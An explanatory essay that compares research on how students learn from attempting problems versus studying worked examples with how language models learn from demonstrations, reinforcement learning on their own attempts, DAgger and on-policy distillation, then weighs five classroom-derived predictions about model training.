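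Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, object that the comparison group in the 2014 work had an artificial lesson. After learning the formula, these students had to spend a long time solving one problem in several ways, which few teachers would ask of a class that already knew the method. The objection is fair, but the problem is hard to avoid. Changing only the order of two activities forces one group to do them in an unnatural order, and giving each group a natural lesson instead changes several things at once.

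### Complex material

Ashman and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with Australian pupils about ten years old. The pupils had to find the most efficient of several light bulbs. For example, bulb A might use 30 joules of electrical energy per second and give out 15 as light, while bulb B might use 20 and give out 12. B is more efficient, at 60 per cent against 50, but many pupils choose A because it gives out more light. One group worked on such problems for 15 minutes and then had a 25-minute lecture. The other group had the lecture first. Each group also spent 15 minutes on a reading task about another subject.

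On a test six days later, the pupils who had started with the lecture did better on similar problems, with an effect size of 0.56. They also did better on transfer problems, but that effect, 0.47, was not quite significant. In the second experiment, the problems gave the heat from each bulb instead of the light, so pupils had to do a subtraction first. By the researchers' count, this raised the number of interacting elements from eight to twelve. The lecture-first group again did better, with effect sizes of 0.57 on similar problems and 0.56 on transfer problems, both significant.

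From this, Ashman and colleagues conclude that explicit instruction should come first when element interactivity is high. Chen and Kalyuga (2020), in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first*, also suggest that interactivity may determine which order works. Zhang and Sweller (2024), in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*, suggest the same for investigations in science lessons. But the bulb experiments are weak evidence that complexity is what matters, because adding four elements hardly changed the size of the effects and, as Ashman and colleagues acknowledge, they did not test simple material.

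The design also differs from Kapur's in a way that could explain the result. The lecture-first group practised the method for 15 minutes after learning it. The other group followed the teacher's calculations during the lecture and then went on to the reading task. Kapur's students, by contrast, had practice problems at the end. The test awarded marks for correct calculations and choices of bulb, so practice probably mattered a great deal. Even so, productive failure is not supposed to weaken students' procedural skill, and for these pupils it did. They were also at the age for which the 2021 meta-analysis found a slight advantage for instruction first.

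The interactivity account has its own difficulty with the footballer study, where attempting first helped even though the standard deviation involves many linked steps. Ashman and colleagues answer that questions about concepts probably have fewer interacting elements than calculations do. For example, a conceptual question in one study they cite asked children to define the equals sign. Their explanation is plausible for a definition, but less so for a question that asks students to find the flaw in an invented measure of spread.

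### Design fidelity as a defence

Defenders of productive failure often respond to negative results by saying the experiment did not follow the method's design. In *When Productive Failure Fails*, Sinha and Kapur (2019) examined this response across 60 comparisons between attempting first and being taught first. They checked, among other things, whether students worked in groups and whether the teacher's explanation built on the students' own solutions.

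| Result | Comparisons | Students worked in groups | Teacher built on students' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting first was better | 36 | 69% | 64% |
| No significant difference | 17 | 53% | 35% |
| Being taught first was better | 7 | 0% | 0% |

The pattern fits the theory, because much of the consolidation phase is missing if the students' solutions are never compared with the standard one. In the bulb experiments, for example, the lecture addressed a common mistake but was not built around what the pupils had written. But the teacher did not use the students' solutions in 13 of the 36 successful comparisons either, so this step cannot be essential.

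Studies that follow the productive failure design more closely also tend to be less tightly controlled. In the 2021 meta-analysis, comparisons that randomly assigned students and changed only the order of problem-solving and instruction met 32 per cent of the design criteria on average. Classroom comparisons, in which the teachers or materials might also differ, met 77 per cent. The effects did not differ significantly between the two kinds of study, which is somewhat reassuring, but most of the evidence for the full design comes from studies that are worse at isolating what caused the improvement. And if every failure is blamed on poor implementation, no experiment can count against the theory.

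### Whether the attempt has to be one's own

In productive failure, students both produce solutions and see them fail. Kapur and Bielaczyc separated these two experiences in another classroom experiment. One class of boys generated solutions to the footballers problem, while another class spent the same two lessons evaluating and ranking seven solutions from earlier students, which the researchers had rewritten as clear worked examples. Both classes then had the same instruction. The class that generated solutions scored 4.77 out of 10 on conceptual insight and the class that evaluated them scored 3.44, although the two did equally well on calculation and data analysis. In 2014, Kapur also reported that students who evaluated other people's failed solutions learned less than those who produced their own, but more than those who had instruction first.

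Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2021), in *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, suspected that these students had seen too little of the failure. A finished page of calculations does not show what its author was trying to do, or why the author dropped one idea for another. The researchers randomly assigned students aged about 16, from nine classes at five German secondary schools, to one of three groups, and analysed results from 173 of them.

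One group worked on a version of the footballers problem for 45 minutes. Another watched a video of a student working on it and thinking aloud. The third saw only pictures of that student's solutions, each for as long as the student had taken to write it. The student wrote six solutions, and the best contained two of the four parts of the standard solution. Nobody told the observers that the solutions were wrong. Within a week, all three groups had the same lesson and then took a test. The lesson went through typical failed solutions and explained why the standard one was better.

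| Before the lesson | Conceptual score (out of 7) | Procedural score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Watched another student's whole failed attempt | 3.03 | 2.55 |
| Saw only the failed solutions | 2.52 | 2.42 |
| Attempted the problem | 2.24 | 2.26 |

Hartmann and colleagues had predicted that watching the whole process would be as good as attempting the problem. Students who watched scored a little over half a standard deviation higher on conceptual knowledge, while procedural scores did not differ significantly. The conceptual advantage was significant only for students who scored at least 4.52 on a ten-point test of prerequisites, such as reading graphs and calculating means. These students made up about 59 per cent of the two groups. More prior knowledge went with clearly higher conceptual scores among students who watched, but made little difference among those who attempted the problem.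 One possible reason is that watching left students free to think about why a solution did not work, which is easier for someone who knows the basics.

The experiment also casts doubt on an explanation many researchers give for productive failure, that it makes students aware of gaps in their knowledge. The students who attempted the problem reported more awareness of these gaps than either group of observers, but did not learn more as a result. Awareness was also unrelated to the conceptual score within each group.

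But the students who worked on the problem did rather badly. They produced about three solutions each, and their best solutions contained about one of the four parts of the standard solution. Students in an earlier study with the same materials averaged about four solutions and two parts. The students in the German experiment worked alone in a full classroom, where they could stop trying without anyone noticing, while Kapur and Bielaczyc's boys worked in threes and produced about seven solutions per group. The German experiment therefore compared watching a fairly good failed attempt with producing a poor one. The result is still useful to teachers, since many students will produce poor attempts, but it leaves open whether watching would be better than working in a productive group. Hartmann and colleagues also had no instruction-first group, so they could not tell whether any of the three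 activities was better than going straight to the lesson.

A wider comparison gives little reason to insist on an unaided attempt. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) pooled 118 comparisons between solving problems before instruction and other ways to prepare for it. Help during the attempt made no significant difference (the effect of working without it was −0.08). Solving problems had an advantage of 0.22 over activities such as studying examples, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.06 to 0.51).

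Correct examples can also prepare students for a lesson. *Learning by exploring* (Newman and DeCaro) describes two experiments by Glogger-Frey and colleagues (2015) in which students learned more from a lesson if they had first studied a worked solution than if they had tried to invent one, with effect sizes of about 0.7. In a later study by the same group, the students who tried to invent a solution were given extra practice, and inventing worked better.

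Newman and DeCaro then compared the two activities in three experiments on the standard deviation with university students. Studying worked examples was better in the first experiment. In the second, the two activities were equally good, and exploring the topic before instruction was better overall than the usual order. The third may explain the difference, because worked examples had an advantage only when students had taken a pretest. The pretest in the first experiment asked which of two cinemas had more consistent attendance, a smaller version of the footballers problem, so those students had briefly attempted the problem before they saw someone else's correct solution.

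## Machine learning's own arguments for each side

Machine-learning researchers also disagree about whether a model learns better from demonstrations or from its own attempts, but their arguments come from the mathematics of training rather than from psychology. Supporters of demonstrations point out that if a model fails every attempt, an automatic check has nothing to reward. Supporters of learning from attempts reply that a model trained only on an expert's text has never had to continue from its own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues accept both points, saying that demonstrations can show a model behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, and that its own attempts improve it in the situations it actually reaches.

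### Problems that give no signal

GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, so a group gives no signal if all its attempts fail or all succeed. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent.

For a given problem, the share of silent groups depends only on the pass rate p and the number of attempts n. The attempts are independent, so all n succeed with probability pⁿ and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Every other group is mixed:

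share of mixed groups = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For groups of eight attempts, this gives:

| Pass rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.0% | 66.3% | 33.7% |

At a pass rate of 0.001, only about one group in 125 contains a success, so the model writes around 1,000 attempts for each useful comparison. At 0.95, two groups in three contain only successes and so provide no comparison, but this matters much less because the model has little left to learn about the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore treats groups in which every attempt fails as the central case, since the model has not yet written a correct solution that training could reinforce.

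Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups are in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Its published data record how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved each problem in 64 attempts. They estimate that 44 per cent of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17 per cent with groups of 64. The model solved 11.2 per cent of the problems either every time or never, and Bay and Yearick say these would stay silent at any group size. That claim is too strong, because a model with a true pass rate of 0.5 per cent on a problem has a 73 per cent chance of failing it 64 times in a row. A larger sample would therefore include successes on some of these problems.

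Developers can replace groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, keeps sampling problems until every group in the batch contains both successes and failures. In an experiment with the model Qwen2.5-32B, this step raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 42 to 50 per cent. This was the largest gain from any of the recipe's changes, but the step was added last and might have helped more or less in a different order.

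However, replacing a silent group doesn't help the model learn to solve the problem that produced it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that *DAPO* discards most hard problems and trains on a narrow band of medium ones. It instead gives harder problems more attempts. This works for moderately hard problems but soon takes a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 0.1, seven attempts are enough for an even chance of at least one success, while at 0.001 it takes 693.

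Bay and Yearick mention methods that compare attempts with a fixed reference instead of with their own group, so that eight failures all receive a negative score. The model then moves away from those eight answers, but it has no correct answer to move towards. Subtracting a different constant also leaves the average update over many samples unchanged. Without division by the standard deviation, that update points from the wrong attempts towards the correct ones and is scaled by p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This factor is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.001 at a pass rate of 0.001, a 250-fold difference. In large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation replaces this factor with its square root, which narrows the difference to about 16-fold. This gives hard problems more weight, but only when the group contains a success.

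*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct attempt and performance. This is weak evidence that the missing signal causes the poor performance, because a weaker model fails more problems whatever the reason for its weakness. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives a better idea of how much room there is for improvement. A model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts. The paper calls problems with almost no successes the "dead zone", and it reaches some of them by giving the model the beginning of a solution.

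### What a demonstration adds at any pass rate

The loss for supervised fine-tuning does not include the pass rate. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, then converts these scores into probabilities. If the expert's token has probability π, training pushes up its raw score with a strength of 1 − π. In the example of 2(x + 3) = 14, the weak model gave the expert's "6" a probability of 0.2, so the strength is 0.8. With that same probability, the strength would still be 0.8 if the model had never solved such an equation.

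Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar comparison in terms of information. However long the attempt, a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. It carries less when the outcome is predictable, averaging 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 0.1 and about 0.01 bits at 0.001. With a teacher's text or scores, every token can add information, so a longer solution can teach more.

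Some of that information is only about wording and layout. Thinking Machines Lab cites evidence that a student model can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. If a model already solves the equation 95 per cent of the time by dividing both sides by 2 first, a demonstration that expands the bracket would still push it strongly towards expanding. So a demonstration nearly always changes the model, but may not improve it.

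### How small errors compound

When a model trained only on the expert's text later works alone, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes in it.

Suppose a student makes a serious mistake with probability 0.001 at each step. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If each mistake affected only its own step, the student would still get an average of 999 of every 1,000 steps right. But mistakes can lead to more mistakes. A student that has mistakenly written "2x + 3 = 14" is solving an equation that appears in none of the expert's solutions, and it may do worse there than it did in training.

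In the worst case, the student never recovers and every step after the first mistake is wrong as well. Step t is then wrong whenever a mistake has occurred by that point. If ε is the probability of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

[1 − (1 − ε)] + [1 − (1 − ε)²] + … + [1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ]

With ε = 0.001, this comes to 4.9 wrong steps in 100, 18.8 in 200 and 368 in 1,000. Doubling the length from 100 steps to 200 almost quadruples the number of wrong steps.

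Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general result. Let ε now be the student's average error rate in the situations, or states, that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

student's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The chance of a mistake somewhere in T steps is at most Tε, and a student that has gone wrong can lose at most 1 per step, or T in total. Its expected loss is therefore at most T²ε. For some tasks the loss does grow with the square of the length, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

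A better bound is available if ε is the error rate in the states that the student itself visits. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

student's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

To see why, suppose the expert performs all T steps, and then the student takes over one more step at a time. Each change adds at most u to the total cost, and only if the student makes a mistake at that step, so all the changes add at most uTε. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and mistakes that cost at most 5, the extra cost is at most 5. The quadratic bound for the same case is 1,000, which is too high to guarantee anything.

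The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road can steer back, so u is small. If the car has gone over a cliff, the expert can do nothing for the remaining steps, so u is about as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

### DAgger

To reach the linear bound, a student has to learn what to do in its own states. Ross and colleagues proposed a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

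1. The expert performs the task, and a program records each state with the expert's action.
2. The student trains to predict the expert's actions.
3. The student performs the task and gets into states of its own, including some that follow mistakes.
4. The expert states what it would have done in each of them.
5. The program adds these states and answers to all the earlier data, and the student trains again on the whole collection.
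6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds, after which a test on separate data selects the best version of the student.

In step 3, the expert can take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor student does not spend time in states a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the student acts alone after the first round, often worked best.

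For the equation, the student might write "2x + 3 = 14", and the expert might continue with "Wait, the 3 also needs doubling." This gives the next version of the student an example of how to correct the mistake, which the expert's own solutions would not contain. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on more physical tasks, and it outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

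After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one version of the student is guaranteed to achieve the linear bound, apart from a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the states collected during training. If no policy the student can learn performs well in the states its mistakes led to, ε is large and the guarantee is weak.

DAgger also needs an expert who will answer at every state the student reaches. Few people would do this for millions of half-finished algebra solutions, but another model can.

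Lambert cautions that the bounds are more of an analogy when applied to language models. The bounds count wrong actions, whereas a language model's loss compares probabilities. Many differences from the expert are also harmless. For example, a student that divides by 2 when the expert would have expanded the bracket has made no mistake.

### When imitation avoids the penalty for length

The quadratic bound assumes that the error rate per step stays the same as solutions get longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this assumption is too pessimistic for the loss used in supervised fine-tuning.

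They analyse whole solutions instead of single steps. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state. The student and the expert are then in identical states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere is the same whether one follows the expert's solution or lets the student write. If the student gives a 99 per cent probability to the expert's entire solution, it will also write that solution 99 per cent of the time when it works alone.

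When they do disagree, the student can lose at most R, the largest total reward for a solution. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student's average reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the student could have learned. The length of the solution appears only through R. For a mathematics problem with a single mark for the correct answer, R is 1 and length does not matter. If every step can earn a mark, R equals the number of steps and the shortfall grows linearly with length.

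This does not contradict the earlier example. A student with an error rate of 0.001 per step reproduces only 37 per cent of 1,000-step solutions, so by this standard it has learned the expert's behaviour poorly. Longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from, so a student can reach a lower error rate per step from the same number of them.

The two main conditions for this result are that the student can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and that it uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Foster and colleagues also prove that under these conditions no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better across all tasks. If the expert sometimes acts randomly, the student may need many more demonstrations, but consulting the expert still brings no general advantage.

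Foster and colleagues had students imitate experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the students' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a simple language task, where the model had to close a series of brackets in the correct order. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert, and their rough measure of the expert network's complexity rose with length.

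In distillation, the doubtful condition is that the student can represent the expert, because the student is often much smaller than its teacher. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated rule, but a simple second action can correct any mistake. A student that only studies demonstrations has to learn the complicated rule, while one trained with DAgger quickly learns the correction. They admit that the task is contrived. Still, a small model that cannot follow all of a large model's reasoning is in a similar position, and it may do better by learning to correct its own reasoning.

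### Why checking may be easier to learn than solving

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why training a model on its own attempts should help at all. Suppose developers have human preferences between pairs of texts. They can train the model directly on these preferences, or first train a reward model on them and then use it to score the model's own attempts for training. The second method adds no new human judgements, and the reward model can only lose information from the original data. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same model under idealised assumptions. In practice, the second method usually gives better results.

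They reproduced this gap in a careful comparison on summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods used the same starting model, preferences and training algorithm. To learn from its own attempts, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and training favoured the best over the worst. GPT-4o then compared each method's summaries with reference summaries. The model trained on its own attempts won about 10 to 12 percentage points more often, whether the researchers used all of the preference data or only part.

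Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage to a generation–verification gap, meaning that a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. For example, someone who doesn't know how to solve 2(x + 3) = 14 can still check that x = 4 is correct by substituting it. Limited data may therefore be enough to learn a fairly simple judge of answers, but not to learn directly how to write good ones. Training a model to satisfy the judge then restricts the search to behaviour that a simple judge would reward.

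If this explanation is right, the advantage of learning from one's own attempts should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. The researchers tested this in two ways. When the summaries were only two words long, learning from its own attempts improved the model's win rate by about one point at most. They also tried a reward based on word overlap with a human's summary, which a judge could predict perfectly only by knowing all the human summaries. Here, learning from its own attempts didn't improve the model. Further direct training still raised the overlap score slightly, so the model had not reached the maximum. These tests support the explanation fairly well, although short summaries and word overlap differ from ordinary summarising in other ways.

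The puzzle is less acute for RLVR, which usually checks each new attempt against the correct answer or a set of tests. The result can therefore add information that the demonstrations lacked. The generation–verification gap still helps explain why RLVR suits mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

Swamy and colleagues also question whether learning from its own attempts teaches a language model to recover from mistakes, since the model cannot delete a token it has written. But it can write "Wait" and then correct the mistake, as reasoning models often do. RLVR will reinforce the correction if it leads to the right answer.

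### On-policy distillation as a combination of both

Thinking Machines Lab cites DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation. As in DAgger, the student learns from states it reaches itself, but the teacher scores the student's tokens instead of writing a continuation. These scores don't require a correct answer, so a group of eight failed attempts can still produce thousands of scores.

Thinking Machines Lab tested on-policy distillation on Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model without post-training. The lab first trained the model on 400,000 demonstrations from a larger model, which brought its score on AIME 2024 to 60 per cent. It then estimated how many FLOPs (individual arithmetic operations by the computer) it would take to raise the score to 70 per cent, either with more demonstrations or with on-policy distillation.

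| Further training | AIME 2024 | Student's computation (FLOPs) | Teacher's computation (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, up to 2 million in total | about 70% (extrapolated) | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, about 150 steps | 70% | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation uses about 9 times less compute than training on two million demonstrations if the demonstrations already exist, and about 30 times less if the teacher first has to write them. In GPU hours, the first saving is closer to 18-fold, because the teacher can score many tokens in parallel. Nobody ran the training on two million demonstrations, though. Thinking Machines Lab extrapolated from smaller amounts of data, so the true savings could be larger or smaller.

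Qwen3's developers compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, both starting from a model that scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 processor hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours.

In another, closer comparison, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with roughly 50 to 100 times less computation. It also came close to the teacher's performance when all 5,120 of its attempts were at a single problem. One problem has only one answer to learn, so nearly everything the copy learned must have come from the scores the teacher gave its attempts.

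These savings are real, but they come from copying a skill rather than discovering it. The teacher in the last experiment existed only because reinforcement learning had already found better ways to solve the problems. Thinking Machines Lab makes the same distinction, saying that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for good strategies, and that distillation is a shortcut once a model has found them.

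On-policy distillation also partly suffers from the missing-signal problem, because the teacher can reward a token only if the student writes it. A student that knows nothing about a subject may never write the tokens the teacher would prefer, so the scores mostly penalize the tokens it does write. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab generally trains the student on demonstrations first.

In *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* (2026), Li Jiang argues that the method moves the problem of unfamiliar states from the student to the teacher. After a long stretch of the student's reasoning, the teacher has to score text it would never have written, and its scores become less reliable. Some researchers have therefore cut the student's attempts to as few as 100 tokens, with comparable results.

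Jiang also points out that even a perfect teacher cannot show the student a complete correction in this way. After "2x + 3 = 14", the teacher may score "Wait" highest, but the next token it scores comes from the student's original text, which continues with the wrong equation. The student may learn to stop and reconsider, but it gets no example of what should follow. DAgger has the same limitation if the expert gives only one action at each state. Jiang and colleagues propose that the teacher rewrite the failed attempt, keeping the useful parts, so that the student can train on the whole correction.

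Leading developers nevertheless use on-policy distillation widely in 2026. Lambert describes how DeepSeek combined several teachers to train V4-Pro, and how Xiaomi did the same for MiMo-V2-Flash. Separate groups within a company can train specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and a single student then learns from all the specialists' feedback on its own attempts. The weight given to each teacher depends on the problem. The теachers and student must also split text into tokens the same way, which is easy to arrange when one company builds them all.

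A developer whose model is already the strongest has no stronger model for it to learn from. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trained Composer 2.5 partly by using the model as its own teacher. A judge compares the model's attempts with a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one. Cursor then trains the model to write, without the hint, what it would have written with the hint. This doesn't require a stronger teacher, but it only works for mistakes that the judge can recognise and the model can correct when given a hint.

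## From students to models: five predictions and the reasons to doubt them

The arguments in machine learning about missing signals and compounding errors do not depend on how students learn. We might still be able to use research on students to predict something about models, but only after deciding which part of model training corresponds to which part of a lesson.

| In the classroom | In model training | Where the match is loose |
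|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Pass rate before training | A model can know most of a solution and still fail |
| Studying a worked example | SFT on a demonstration | A student can skim or skip steps, while SFT trains on every token |
| Solving problems | RLVR, or SFT on the model's own correct samples | A student remembers a failed attempt without a reward |
| Instruction after an attempt | SFT on correct solutions after training on own attempts | A teacher can discuss what the student wrote |
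| Transfer | Harder or altered tasks | The model may have seen similar tasks in pretraining |

Researchers already use pass rates in this way. Yu, Lee and Feng (2026), in *STRETCH the Boundaries*, start from the educational idea of a "stretch zone" between tasks that are too easy and tasks that are out of reach. Their model writes problems and solves them. If it solves a problem with pass rate p, it receives a reward of (p(1 − p))^α for having written it. The reward is highest at a pass rate of 0.5, and α sets how sharply it falls on either side.

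But a low pass rate does not always mean little knowledge. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, describe a problem about wind pressure on a sail whose last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. Their untrained model wrote 12.7 in 57.8 per cent of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3 per cent. If only 12.8 counted as correct, this model would look like a beginner even though it usually got every step right.

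A developer also can't infer what a model knows from a school curriculum. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on text suitable for American elementary schools, up to fifth grade. The model was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, which children learn first. Further training also improved its mathematics above fifth-grade level much less than that of a similar model whose pretraining text had no such limit. So one model could fail a problem because its training text never covered the ideas, while another could fail the same problem because it rarely uses ideas that its training text did cover.

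### The predictions and what would refute them

The reversal prediction is that models learn more from demonstrations than from their own attempts on problems with low pass rates, and less on problems with high pass rates. It comes from the experiments in which worked examples helped beginners and held back more advanced learners. The prediction would be wrong if the same method worked better at both low and high pass rates. Problems with high pass rates are the more informative test, because RLVR has almost no successes to reward when the pass rate is near zero, so demonstrations should work better there whether or not models resemble students.

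The failure-first prediction, which comes from productive failure, is that a model learns more from a demonstration after it has attempted the problem and failed. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same problems and demonstrations, with one copy attempting the problems first and the other seeing the demonstrations first. The prediction fails if the copy that attempted the problems first does no better afterwards, especially on altered tasks, where students showed the benefit. Researchers would also need to compare failed attempts with successful ones, because if both prepared the model equally well, the benefit would come from practice rather than failure.

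Fit is the prediction that correct examples near the learner's level teach more than an expert's most advanced ones. It draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) describes as the space between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with support. The prediction would be wrong if the strongest expert's solutions taught weak models at least as much as simpler correct solutions to the same problems. Both sets of solutions have to be correct, or the effect of accuracy could be mistaken for the effect of difficulty.

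The fading prediction is that partial solutions work better than complete solutions or no help if they shrink as the model improves. For 2(x + 3) = 14, a model might at first get the solution up to 2x = 8, later only 2x + 6 = 14, and finally just the equation. The prediction fails if either complete solutions or unaided practice work just as well. The test also needs a group that gets a constant amount of help, since partial solutions might be useful even without fading.

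The transfer prediction is that the advantage of learning from one's own attempts is larger on altered tasks than on familiar ones. If a model trained on demonstrations solved 80 per cent of equations like those in its training and 50 per cent of equations with x on both sides, and a model trained on its own attempts solved 82 and 60 per cent, the advantage would grow from 2 points to 10. Scores of 90 and 55 for the second model would count against the prediction, because its advantage would shrink from 10 points to 5. Scores near 100 per cent would be hard to interpret because they leave little room for an advantage. This prediction has the weakest support from classroom research. Students who attempted problems before a lesson did better on transfer, but they also had the lesson, and in Paas and Van Merriënboer's geometry experiment, studying examples produced better transfer than attempting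 problems.

### The case against carrying the findings over

According to cognitive load theory, the worked-example effect occurs because searching for a solution leaves a student with less working memory for learning. Search does not compete with learning in this way when a model is trained. SFT involves no search. In RLVR, the model first writes its attempts, and the training program then calculates how to change its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A long, confused attempt does not leave less capacity for that calculation. This is the strongest objection to comparing models with students, because the theory's explanation depends on that competition.

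Models also do not seem to share the human limit on short-term memory. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model managed sequences of up to 20. But the people and the models did not face quite the same task. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people see the items one after another and have to keep them in mind, whereas researchers usually put all the items in the model's context, the text it can consult while answering. A perfect score may therefore show only that the model can look back at the items. Even so, the comparison between students and models remains doubtful, because a model can also look back at the earlier steps of a demonstration during SFT.

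Other researchers do find limits that resemble those of working memory. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that models of all sizes retrieve information less accurately as interfering information builds up, even when the text is well within the length they can process. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply cognitive load theory to prompts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. More detailed instructions reduced perplexity on hard tasks from 120.5 to 85.4 but raised it slightly on easy ones, from 3.37 to 3.45. This resembles help that benefits a struggling learner but hinders a competent one, although the rise on easy tasks is tiny. Shang and colleagues call the likeness functional and "not mechanistically identical". Both findings also concern how a model uses text in its context, and neither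 shows a limit on what training can store in its weights.

That difference can reverse the effect of a teaching method. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) had networks learn to sort items into two categories. A network that learned by changing its weights did better when the items came in random order. When all of category A came before category B, it forgot A while learning B. A network that used examples in its context, with its weights fixed, did better with the categories in separate blocks, provided a simple rule divided them. The researchers had prepared this second network on blocked examples, so they partly built in this result, but ordinary language models also did better with blocks in a related task. The paper compares learning from context to human working memory. If that comparison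 is right, a student reading a worked example may be more like a model with an example in its prompt than a model undergoing SFT.

Another reason to doubt the failure-first prediction is that a model may not retain anything from its failed attempts. A student will probably remember a failed attempt when the teacher explains the solution, but a model's attempt does not change its weights unless the training program uses it. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the model may therefore start SFT exactly as if it had never tried the problem. For the failures to have a chance of affecting what it learns, developers have to penalise them, have a teacher score them, or put a failed attempt in the prompt beside the correct solution. Each of these adds feedback that the classroom experiment did not have in the same form.

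Models also tolerate far more repetition than people do. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small model with RLVR on a single problem, sampling 1,024 attempts at each training step. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent. The model soon solved the training problem almost every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising. Its reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish only after about 1,400 steps, or some 1.4 million attempts. Boredom and motivation may explain part of expertise reversal in people, but they have no obvious counterpart in models.

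It is also doubtful whether this training resembles practice. The same model gained about 27 points on MATH500 from training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from skills the model already had, or from putting its answers in the expected format.

Forgetting could produce a false match in the opposite direction. If SFT on new demonstrations damages an old skill, a capable model will get worse after studying examples, much as an advanced student might. *SLATE* (2026), a test of AI-generated teaching slides, reports that a student model scored 70 per cent before seeing slides on a language and dropped by 30 per cent afterwards. *SLATE* attributes the drop to expertise reversal, with the slides interfering with what the model already knew. But the model also got every question right on a test of closely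 related material. The drop might reflect interference, a difference between the two sets of questions, or chance, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise a similar inference, that the mind works like a network if the network behaves like people. A University of Basel (2021) abstract of their argument calls this error "affirming the consequent". The reversal prediction is that if models learn as students do, demonstrations will lose their advantage as pass rates rise. Even if demonstrations do lose it, it doesn't follow that models learn as students do, because forgetting or a change in the reward signal could have the same result.

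Even an apparent similarity between models and people may really be a difference. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found that models recognised items less accurately after longer lists, which resembles a human weakness. But they also note that the effect of list length on recognition in people becomes small or disappears when experimenters control for attention and timing.

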